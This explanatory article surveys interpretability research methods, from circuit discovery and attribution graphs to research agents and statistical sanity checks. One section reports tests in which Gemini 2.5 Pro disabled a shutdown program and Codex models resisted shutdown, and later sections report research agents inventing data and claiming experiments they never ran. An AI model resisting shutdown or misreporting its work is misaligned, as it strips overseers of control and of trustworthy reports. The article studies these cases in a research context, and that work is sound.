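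DeepMind's team agrees with much of the criticism of the approach. It says it was disappointed by ambitious work, including its own, and that several critics were right earlier. But it says this work also produced useful tools and real discoveries, such as signs that language models plan ahead.

The charge of deference is harder to judge. Hendrycks offered no evidence about why individual researchers chose their projects. Cammarata's story is compatible with deference, but also with people looking at a figure and finding it persuasive. If he is right, much of the field relied on one example for years without finding a second, which is a failure whatever their motives were.

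Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to the kind of reasoning the post recommends. He expected that thinking in terms of impact, comparative advantage and a ten-year payoff would steer people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. He considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than much of the safety work he was criticising, but saw it as another step towards giving up on understanding intelligence.

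Nanda and colleagues anticipated this objection and say it might be true. Their team disagrees about how much curiosity-driven work to do, and they want part of the field to keep doing it. They argue only that the next researcher to choose a direction should probably choose the pragmatic one, because basic science attracts more people than its value justifies.

They admit that it is hard to tell how many people work on each approach. A 2025 review of AI safety research roughly estimates the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers under *Reverse engineering* and 30 to 60 under *Other interpretability*, which combines pragmatic work with several unconventional approaches. These figures tend to support DeepMind's view, but the categories are loose and the estimates predate Anthropic's shift, so the balance may have changed.

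Other commenters questioned Ngo's picture of progress. One held that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, so people who can reduce risk that way should normally do so. Another observed that curiosity had also driven AI research itself, and so had contributed to the dangers under discussion. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, and that with deep learning the field put this aim on hold in favour of more legible metrics. DeepMind's experience with SAEs supports his suspicion of metrics, although the team drew the opposite lesson and looked for better ones.

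Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for either side, because nobody remembers the curious people who found nothing. DeepMind's own post contains a better argument against strict limits, in its description of how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful along the way. One project he supervised, led by Christina Lu, began with the question "What is the Assistant?" The team tried things for a month or two without a definite goal, then noticed that the largest pattern of variation in its data seemed to correspond to the model's assistant character. The team needed this finding before it could ask a measurable question, such as whether holding the pattern at a high level makes a model harder to manipulate.

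Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the project might have led nowhere if the team had insisted on a proxy task from the beginning. They attribute its success to good taste and to early access to new models, where exploration is likely to turn up something interesting. They think most researchers have less of both advantages and should keep the limits. This is reasonable advice for someone studying a familiar open model, but it also means that the freedom to follow curiosity depends heavily on working for a company with early access to new models.

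Defenders of ambitious work can argue that DeepMind gave up on one way of doing it. DeepMind thought full reverse engineering was out of reach partly because of superposition and the persistent errors of SAEs. If Cammarata is right, researchers can avoid much of both problems by studying neurons directly. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses examined have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that the figures depend on how strictly one defines a single job.

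Other researchers are unconvinced. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays some reactions reported by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

Some of DeepMind's obstacles would remain even if neurons were readable. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts often compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. Modern systems also generate long chains of text and call outside software as they work, so an explanation of a single step covers very little of what they do.

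DeepMind's post proposes judging ambitious methods, like all others, by what they let people do. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons this way in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, as part of the Anthropic Fellows program. Neurons mostly detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering models, neurons worked about as well as trained methods. This makes them a useful tool that needs no additional training, but a neuron can be useful for steering even when researchers don't understand most of the model.

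### One question taken through the procedure

In some tests, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. DeepMind's team investigated why, and Nanda and colleagues describe this work as a good example of their approach.

The question matters for safety because an alarming action can have an innocent cause. Nanda gives the example of a model putting a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. The model may be plotting or it may be confused, and he expects a proper response only if somebody can make a rigorous case for what happened and why. The North Star was therefore telling real misalignment from behaviour that merely looks like it, and the proxy task was explaining shutdown resistance in a current model.

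The team studied Gemini 2.5 Pro as it solved maths problems in a computer terminal, where it had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, it received a message that running the command again would shut down the machine. The shutdown depended on a small program that the model sometimes disabled, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown.

Self-preservation was one obvious hypothesis. The team started by reading the chain of thought, because methods that use the internals took a lot of compute on a model of this size. The model appeared to be having trouble reconciling two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. This suggested a second hypothesis, that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. A researcher attached to SAEs might instead have started by searching for a self-preservation feature, and might well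 have found one that looked right.

The second hypothesis was falsifiable because it implied that the resistance would disappear if the prompt stated that shutdown took absolute precedence. The team added this statement to the prompt, and Gemini complied every time. The team ended the investigation there, without examining the model's internals.

The result is strong evidence against a determined effort to survive, at least in this setting. It doesn't fully establish that the model was confused, because a model with a mild preference for finishing its work might also obey a firmer order. A further test could remove the conflict by telling the model about the shutdown only after it has finished all its problems. If it still disabled the program, neither confusion about priorities nor a wish to finish could be the reason.

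Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, still occasionally resisted shutdown under the clearer prompt. DeepMind's team guessed that such models might treat the shutdown program as a coding puzzle, but it couldn't examine their internals because OpenAI hasn't released them. The procedure would continue with probes and steering on an open model that behaved the same way. A researcher could build a steering vector from prompts about coding puzzles, predict that subtracting it would reduce the resistance, and allow two weeks for the test.

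## How a working session goes from a prompt to an explanation

Once researchers have chosen a question, they work in short rounds of running the model, looking at the output and deciding what to run next. Method papers describe how these rounds should go, and case studies report tidied-up versions of them. The most complete records come from AI agents, because software can log every step they take.

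### The standard circuit workflow

Researchers looking for a circuit tend to follow similar steps. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) set these out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They inferred them from earlier papers, not from watching anyone work:

1. Choose a behaviour, collect prompts that produce it, and pick a metric for how strongly the model shows it.
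2. Decide what counts as a part of the model, such as an attention head or a single neuron.
3. Patch activations, usually working backwards from the output, and prune the parts and connections that make little difference.

Researchers repeat these steps with slightly different prompts or smaller parts until they are satisfied, and work out what each remaining part does.

In one of the earlier papers, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 small compares numbers. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model continues with a number above 17. Their metric was the total probability of the larger numbers minus that of the others. For comparison prompts without this constraint, they used sentences whose first year ended in 01. They traced the comparison to late layers that make larger numbers more likely, and then found earlier parts that respond to the 17.

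Another researcher could have chosen differently at every step, including what to replace a patched activation with. Some use zeros or an average over many prompts, which can push the model into states it would not normally reach. Others, including Conmy and colleagues, prefer the activation's value from another prompt.

Conmy and colleagues automated the third step with a program called ACDC. It tries removing each connection in turn and makes the removal permanent if

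D(circuit without the connection) − D(current circuit) < τ

Here D measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's, and τ is a threshold the researcher sets. On the number task, the program kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

The program saves a lot of work, but its results still depend heavily on the researcher's choices. On two tiny models that run a known algorithm, it recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced the connections' values with zeros, but did poorly when it used values from other prompts. In one case, even the order in which it visited the connections changed the result.

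### Calculating a patching effect

To compare patches, researchers usually express each one's effect as a share of the gap between two normal runs. In the earlier example, the model runs on the Colosseum prompt with one activation from the Eiffel Tower run, and the effect is

effect = (M with the patch − M for the Colosseum) ÷ (M for the Eiffel Tower − M for the Colosseum)

M is the metric. A common choice is the score for *Paris* minus the score for *Rome*. Scores are the numbers the model converts into probabilities. The values below are invented.

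| Run | *Paris* | *Rome* | M | Effect on M | Effect on the probability of *Paris* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum, unchanged | 2 | 8 | −6 | 0% | 0% |
| Colosseum with patch A | 7 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 95% |
| Colosseum with patch B | 4 | 7 | −3 | 25% | 5% |
| Eiffel Tower, unchanged | 9 | 3 | 6 | 100% | 100% |

For patch A, the calculation is (3 + 6) ÷ (6 + 6) = 75%. The last column applies the same formula to the probability of *Paris*, assuming that these two words are the only possible outputs.

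Patch B has a sizeable effect on the scores but hardly any on the probability, because the model is still much more likely to output *Rome*. A researcher who discards everything with an effect below 10% would therefore keep that part when measuring scores but discard it when measuring probability. Both metrics are reasonable, so it is safer to choose one before seeing the results.

### From Dallas to Austin

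Researchers using an attribution graph don't need to know in advance which parts of the model to compare. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered *Austin*. They wanted to know whether the model first worked out that the state was Texas or had memorised the answer. Texas appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so any sign of it inside the model would be evidence that the model had worked out the state.

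Instead of tracing individual neurons, the team built a replacement model, in which 30 million learned features stand in for the neurons that process information at each token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. For each pair of active features, the software estimates

influence of A on B = activity of A × strength of the connection from A to B

If a Dallas feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a Texas feature, it contributes 2 to the Texas feature. The Texas feature becomes active if the sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. The replacement model doesn't fully match Claude, so the graph also has error nodes, which represent the difference and which nobody can interpret.

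Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of lines. Pruning software keeps the nodes and lines that most influence the answer. Its default settings typically remove nine nodes in ten and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%. That leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of lines, and researchers use an interactive viewer to decide which paths to follow. Lindsey and colleagues found the raw graphs of little use without this viewer, which takes some time to master.

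Researchers then name each feature using the passages and words on its page, as with an SAE, and the features it connects to. Features that respond to particular words or promote them are the easiest to name, while the more abstract ones in the middle layers take more work. One feature in the Dallas graph responded to text about law and government in Texas. "Texas" is a good enough name for this prompt, where the legal side hardly matters, but it could mislead in a graph about Texan courts. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatically generated names, but generally found human ones more reliable.

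Researchers also merge features with similar roles into a single box by hand. In a graph of a model completing the acronym for the fictional National Digital Analytics Group, three features responded to "digital" in different contexts. The team merged them because only the initial D mattered for the acronym. It tried several automatic methods, but none produced all the groupings it needed. In another graph, the team's Michael Jordan group included a feature that responded more strongly to "synergy" than to his name. These grouping choices largely determine which steps appear in the finished diagram.

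In the Dallas diagram, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote *Austin*. The Dallas features also connected directly to *Austin*. The team had asked whether Claude reasons in two steps or takes a shortcut. Based on the graph, it appears to do both.

These findings described the replacement model, so the team tested them in Claude by suppressing each group of features. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for saying a capital mostly unchanged, and Claude named other state capitals instead. When the team suppressed the features for saying a capital, Claude gave answers that weren't capitals.

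In the strongest test, the researchers swapped Texas for California. They made a second graph, with Oakland in place of Dallas in the prompt, to find features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered *Sacramento*. Similar swaps worked for other places, although places that weren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

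Researchers also have to judge how strongly to change the features in an intervention, and in which layers. In the acronym study, Ameisen and colleagues chose the layers that gave the largest effect on the answer, so their figures show roughly the largest effect each group of features can have. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is guaranteed, because the method holds earlier layers fixed during an intervention and the effects there must match the graph's direct connections. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in Claude's answers. They also named and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they couldn't relabel a feature to fit a result.

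The same team's work on a rhyming couplet about a carrot and a rabbit shows more of how researchers revise a hypothesis than the published Dallas example does. The researchers expected Claude to improvise until the end of the second line and then find a word that rhymed and made sense. Instead, the graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began. The team then tried steering at each token, and only steering at the line break had an effect. They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. Lindsey and colleagues say that many of their results surprised them, but that they didn't record their hypotheses in advance or make a blinded comparison.

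A second test can also contradict an explanation that fit the first. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude adds 36 and 59. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but Claude answered 91. They reported both results and warned readers against overinterpreting such patterns.

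### How long a graph takes and how often it works

Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. Follow-up tests can take longer. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic estimated that the work takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

These figures apply when the method works. Lindsey and colleagues got "satisfying insight" from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. If the failures took just as long, each success would require four to eight hours of reading graphs before any follow-up tests. The true figure could be lower, since people may quickly abandon an unpromising graph.

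All of this is self-reported. The team didn't publish timings, and it judged for itself whether it was satisfied. A newcomer would need longer and might also be satisfied more easily.

### Changes since the first graphs

The original graphs had a large gap because they could show what information had moved between tokens but not why. Attention heads determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, and the team copied those selections from Claude. In the acronym example, the word "National" seemed to have almost no influence, probably because it acted mainly on attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added explanations of these selections to the graphs.

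More people can now make graphs. Anthropic released its circuit-tracing tools in May 2025, and researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind then replicated and extended the work. Neuronpedia published their results with a two-part video series for beginners.

Researchers also name features differently now, because features that look alike can have different effects. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to *Red*, while suppressing the other did nothing. The second feature fed into features for the numerical colour codes used in programming. When the team asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

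The team then tested whether outgoing connections help to identify which of several similar features affects an answer. They made ten groups of three to five similar features, with only one in each group affecting the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. A score of 0 means that it always put the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457, barely better than chance, when it saw only the passages that activate each feature. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promotes and the feature's outgoing connections.

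The test covered only ten groups, and an AI model did the ranking, so human experts might have done better with the same passages. But researchers usually name features from such passages, so the result is a good reason to check a feature's connections before suppressing it.

### Exploring, keeping a log and writing up

Anthropic's researchers also publish short case studies, which they call vignettes. *How does a persona modify the Assistant's response?* (Kauvar, 2025) centers on a single graph. Kauvar told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that this sounded like a big problem for grown-ups and suggested playing with blocks. It gave the right answer when it was told it was a graduate student or given no persona.

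The graph contained a path from "preschool student" to young children, then to role-playing as a child, and finally to "I don't know". Kauvar turned up one feature from this path and asked Claude its age. Claude normally explains that it is an AI, but this time it said, "I'm 5 years old!"

He also noticed a feature for problems that are hard to solve. It was also active for the graduate student, who answered anyway, so it couldn't have caused the refusal on its own. Kauvar changed the number to 25, which the imaginary preschooler could handle, and the feature became inactive. When he amplified the feature, a refusal became more likely. Exploratory work typically follows this pattern, with researchers using each result to choose the next prompt. The vignette ends with follow-up questions but omits any unproductive prompts.

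Experienced mentors advise newcomers to make a new plot every few minutes when experiments run quickly, and to change approach after two hours without learning anything. It is normal to spend more than half a project working out what is going on.

A researcher working this fast can make more plots than they can remember, so it's important to keep a log. The usual advice is to keep a running document of the hypotheses that seem settled, with the experiments and results behind each. Mentors also recommend a weekly meeting with someone more experienced, who can press the researcher to drop a failing project. A write-up should start from one to three claims and the evidence for each, and writing it often reveals a missing experiment.

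Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers follow this advice. The banana conversation at Anthropic is a rare observed session, but it was a demonstration for a journalist, so it probably left out the researcher's notes and any long periods of confusion.

### Handing experiments to coding agents

Coding agents now do much of the typing in these sessions. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

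In the transcripts, between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

Anthropic discusses several teams separately, but not interpretability. The pre-training team, which helps to train Claude, used 54.6% of its sessions to build new software features, and much of that work involved running extra experiments. The Alignment & Safety team used 7.5% of its sessions for visual interfaces, often to display data. Interpretability researchers also run many experiments and read many plots, so they probably use agents in similar ways, but this is an inference.

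Staff preferred to delegate work that was easy to check, dull or low-stakes. One said that throwaway research code "goes straight to Claude". Delegating such code is risky in interpretability. The code for a single patching plot is throwaway, but if it patches the wrong token, the plot may still look normal and a researcher may build a week's work on it.

Delegation also affects how colleagues work together. One employee said that 80–90% of their questions now go to Claude, and a senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked questions less often. In the biology laboratories Dunbar studied, colleagues' questions made scientists reconsider surprising results. But one person said that building and meetings that used to take a couple of weeks could become a working session of a couple of hours with colleagues present. About half of those interviewed reported no change in how their team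 collaborated.

The survey wasn't anonymous, and employees may have rated their company's product too favorably. It also dates from when Claude Opus 4 was Anthropic's strongest model, and delegation has very likely increased a lot since then.

The interpretability start-up Goodfire says in *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) that all its researchers and engineers use AI tools every day. Its experiment agent, Scribe, works in a notebook, so it can load a large model once and then run one small test after another. In an early trial, researchers gave Scribe a model of DNA, an SAE and the genome of *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. It found one that responds to a type of RNA. Goodfire and its collaborators had already reported this feature in a paper.

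The notebook is also a research log. Without one, agents left many nearly identical scripts and image files. Scribe gives each notebook a date and a descriptive name, and keeps the code, results and comments together. But notebooks lack much of what a human colleague would know, such as a discussion on Slack or an idea that someone tried and abandoned months ago. People who work with agents over many sessions often have them write summaries for the next session, because agents lose detail when a long conversation exceeds their memory.

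Goodfire found that its agents were too optimistic. When a bug kept an agent from getting real data, it might invent some. Agents also described poor scores as meaningful and accepted a suspicious 100% accuracy as a breakthrough. One remedy is to have a second AI model review the work. In one case, GPT-5 caught an error in code written by Claude Sonnet 4. Goodfire also runs several agents on the same question and treats agreement between them as a form of replication. Agreement is weaker evidence if the agents use the same model, since they may make the same mistakes.

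Goodfire calls human verification of agents' work the main bottleneck. Chenhao Tan made the same point in a November 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, saying that the difficulty now lay in reviewing and trusting agents' results rather than in getting agents to run experiments. Some agents claimed to have tested a model by removing parts of it when their code showed they hadn't. Tan uses an agent to check whether the work followed its plan, whether rerunning the experiments gives the same results, and whether the findings extend to new cases.

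### Agents that choose their own tests

An agent can also choose the hypotheses and experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the parts of published circuits and asked it to explain what each part does. In each round, the agent reviewed its latest results, wrote down three to five hypotheses and chose its next experiments, with reasons. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool uses per part.

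One of the agent's tasks used the sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary. To test whether an attention head was specific to giving, the agent wrote a new prompt in which Sarah and Michael go to a park and Sarah talks to somebody. It also planned prompts that mention the same person twice. These are sensible controls, and the agent's log records the reasons for them, which human researchers seldom write down.

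The experiments didn't clearly improve the explanations. Haklay and colleagues also gave Opus a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one go, and this worked about as well. This may be partly because Opus remembered at least one of the published circuits and could guess others from superficial clues. Parkhamchuk and Payne, trainees in a mentored research programme, had a similar result with an agent that names features. The agent ran experiments and revised its explanations, but only matched a standard automatic method.

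Sometimes the agent's disagreement with a published explanation was justified. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary passages. The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

Newer agents still have trouble reading results. *SAEScientist-Bench* (September 2026) tested ten leading agents on finding an SAE feature for a given concept. The agents had to write test texts, compare candidates and choose a feature that responded to the concept and could steer the model. They often misread their measurements, chose features that made the model write worse, and confused a concept with the format of the text. For example, an agent looking for a recipe feature might choose one for numbered lists. A researcher who sees only the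 agent's final choice could easily miss these mistakes.

*Mechanist* (August 2026) hands almost the whole session over to agents. A person describes a topic and sets resource limits. One agent proposes hypotheses, another tests them with a library of 32 interpretability methods, and a third checks that the reported results come from experiments that actually ran.

| Decision | Lindsey and colleagues | Haklay and colleagues | *Mechanist* |
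|---|---|---|---|
| What to study | Researchers | Researchers, who supply the task and the circuit | A person, who gives a topic |
| Which hypotheses to consider | Researchers, after reading the graph | Agent | Agent |
| Which experiments to run | Researchers | Agent | Agent |
| How to check the explanation | Researchers, by intervening on the model | A second AI model, by comparison with published explanations | A separate agent |

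As agents take over these decisions, researchers get less practice in the skills they need to supervise the agents. Several of Anthropic's staff worried about this. One said that losing skills mattered more for using AI safely than for doing the work alone. Another occasionally does a task without Claude, even when Claude could easily do it, to stay in practice. An interpretability researcher could similarly name the features in one graph before looking at the agent's names for them.

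## How researchers mislead themselves, and the checks they use

An interpretability researcher makes dozens of small judgements in a session, and confirmation bias can skew any of them. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or remember evidence in ways that favour a belief one already holds. It can affect honest researchers, even those who aren't strongly attached to the belief.

### Testing only the cases that should fit

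In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told young adults that 2-4-6 followed a rule he had in mind for sets of three numbers. They proposed other triples, heard whether each one followed the rule, and announced the rule when they thought they knew it.

A participant in Wason's experiment who suspected the rule was "numbers that go up by two" might try 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, hear yes both times, and announce the wrong rule. The real rule was any three numbers in ascending order. Trying 1-2-7 would have exposed the mistake, because it breaks the suspected rule but still gets a yes. Only six of the 29 participants found the rule without announcing a wrong one first. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, and nine announced at least two.

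*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) argued that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is a "positive test strategy", in which people tend to test cases that they expect, or already know, to have the property in question. This is often sensible, and a positive test can refute a hypothesis. In Wason's puzzle, where the rule is any three numbers in ascending order, someone who suspects "any three even numbers" might try 6-4-2 and be told no. But someone who suspects "numbers that go up by two" will get a yes from every positive test, because all such triples are ascending. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* points out that each yes shows only that the hypothesis is still plausible.

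Naming an SAE feature from its strongest examples is a positive test, because the researcher looks for what passages already known to activate the feature have in common. This can rule out a label that doesn't fit those passages, but it doesn't show whether the feature also responds more weakly to other things, or whether it fails to activate on many passages that fit the label.

Suppose a researcher has labelled a feature "sights in Paris". It is active on 10,000 passages in a large sample of text, with a strength between 0 and 10. All the numbers here are invented.

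| Strength of activation | Active passages | Average strength | Passages about sights in Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 strongest | 20 | 10 | 20 (100%) |
| Other passages above 8 | 180 | 9 | 153 (85%) |
| 4 to 8 | 1,800 | 5 | 540 (30%) |
| Below 4 | 8,000 | 1 | 400 (5%) |
| All | 10,000 | 1.9 | 1,113 (11%) |

The label fits all 20 of the strongest passages but only 11% of all the passages that activate the feature. Weighting each passage by its activation strength, in case the weak activations are just noise, raises the share only to 25%. Most of the feature's activity therefore still concerns something else, perhaps French place names in general. If the sample contains 2,000 passages about sights in Paris, the feature also doesn't activate on 887 of them.

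### One neuron, three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes this happening in BERT, a real language model that Google released in 2018. The team picked neurons in BERT's last layer and looked up the sentences that activated each one most strongly.

A researcher who studies a neuron using only one collection of text can reach a clear, well-supported conclusion about what it responds to and still be wrong. In a collection of Quora questions, for example, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, it responded most to sentences that begin with a date, such as one about the Battle of Britain. In novels, it responded to characters taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

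The team then examined 25 randomly chosen neurons and 33 random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Two readers looked at the ten sentences that activated each one most strongly. Both saw a pattern for 20 of the 25 neurons, and also for 27 of the 33 random directions. Across four collections of text, the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each.

Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens mainly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations and each collection covers only a narrow range of language. The sentences that activate most strongly along almost any direction therefore tend to resemble each other. Their shared topic is real, but it may reflect the collection more than the neuron. The team also found some directions along which particular words became steadily more or less common in all four collections, so it doesn't conclude that BERT's activations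 are meaningless.

### Explanations of models that have learned nothing

Researchers can test an interpretability method by applying it to a model that can't contain what the method is supposed to find. If the output looks just as convincing, it isn't evidence of anything the model learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's answer. The team replaced the classifier's weights (the numbers it learns in training) with random values, one layer after another from the output backwards, and compared the maps.

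For two methods, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, the maps stayed the same even when the whole network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without having learned anything. These methods would have outlined a bird even for a model that couldn't recognise birds, so a convincing outline isn't good evidence of why a model answered "bird".

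Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test because their maps changed with the model. With integrated gradients and gradient × input, an observer could still make out the bird after several rounds of randomisation. But when the team took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero, a change they would have missed if they had judged the maps by eye.

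In a second test, the team shuffled the labels in the training data, so a model could only memorise them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

Such tests can mislead too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation passed on this task. It highlighted the relevant object and produced visibly different maps for a random model. It may have failed before because a picture of a single bird has little to highlight except the bird. A map that doesn't depend on the model still can't explain it, but whether a particular method passes the test may depend on the task.

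Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE. It then read passages with certain words marked and judged from a feature's label whether the marks showed where that feature was active.

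On the largest model, the labels scored about as well for random versions as for the trained version. One probable reason is that even a random network processes the same word in roughly the same way each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the word "Paris" in a model that contains no information about Paris. A control supports this explanation, since the label scores fell almost to chance when the team gave every occurrence of a word new random numbers at the input.

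The trained and random models did differ on another measure, the range of words each feature responded to. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random versions most responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues accept that some features of trained models clearly come from learning, but their result means that a high average label score isn't enough to show that features were learned. The score was more informative for the smallest models, whose random versions scored relatively low.

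Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and partly randomised the SAE. In an ordinary SAE, training determines the direction in the activations that each feature represents. The team instead started each direction at random and kept it close to its starting point. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for the quality of their labels, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. For changing a single fact in the model without disturbing others, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

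This result is limited evidence against SAEs, because each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for learning. When the team fixed the directions completely, the SAEs did noticeably worse at both reconstructing activations and changing facts. But if nearly random directions score almost as well as freely trained ones on the usual measures, a good score is weak evidence that the SAE has found the model's own concepts.

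Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they knew which features an SAE should find. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the 3,200. The fourth recovered 43%. Each design accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, so researchers couldn't have told from this standard measure of reconstruction how many features it had missed.

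### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity appeared to track the emotions, because it tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests. With a 5% threshold, a thousand comparisons will produce about 50 "significant" results by chance. A researcher who tries a patch at 10 positions in each of 20 layers makes 200 comparisons, and should expect about ten such results by chance.

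*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a deeper form, and that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. In particular, they should test it against networks with random weights. If a probe scores well on the real model, the researcher trains the same probe on several random versions and calculates

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of random versions)

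If all 20 random versions score lower than the real model, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If two of them match the real model's score, p is 3/21, or about 0.14, and the finding is no longer convincing.

This test changed the results of some experiments. In one, probes used BERT's activations to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they weren't statistically distinguishable at any layer from probes trained on 100 random versions of BERT. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers beat the random versions. Much of the information was already in the words, so a probe could detect it even when the network had only passed it along.

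In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. Probes on activations from before the model's first layer already explained about 45% of the variation. After those activations passed through random layers, the figure fell to about 38%, and probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than probes on the random ones. This supports the claim that the model learns something about geography in those layers, but the effect is smaller than a comparison with guessing would have suggested.

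A result that fails this test may still be true. In the film-review task, BERT's lead over the random versions grew in its later layers, and a larger experiment might have found a clear difference.

### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

Researchers often try to rule out such mistakes by changing an activation and checking whether the model's answer changes. If it does, they infer that the activation matters, but the intervention may have created the effect it was meant to detect.

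A more precise version of activation patching changes an activation along only one direction, in the hope of finding where the model represents one concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong with a tiny network that simply copies its input. The network turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and calculates

output = 0 × first number + 2 × second number + 1 × third number

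With an input of 3, the three numbers are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. With an input of 7, they are (7, 0, 7) and the output is 7. The network uses only the third number, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is always zero.

Suppose a researcher now runs the network on 3 and patches in the value from the run on 7, along a direction that mixes the first two numbers equally. This makes their sum 7, as in the other run, and leaves their difference at 3. The numbers become (5, 2, 3), and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. The output matches the run on 7 because the patch used the first number, which varies but doesn't affect the output, to change the second, which can affect the output but normally never varies. The researcher might wrongly conclude from the match that the network stores its input in the first two numbers.

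The team found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to predict that John gives something to Mary. An algorithm searched the neurons of one layer for the direction that best changed which name the model predicted. Earlier researchers had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to that prediction.

| What the team patched | Loss of preference for the right name |
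|---|---|
| All the neurons in the layer | −8% (the preference grew slightly) |
| The direction the algorithm found | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% |
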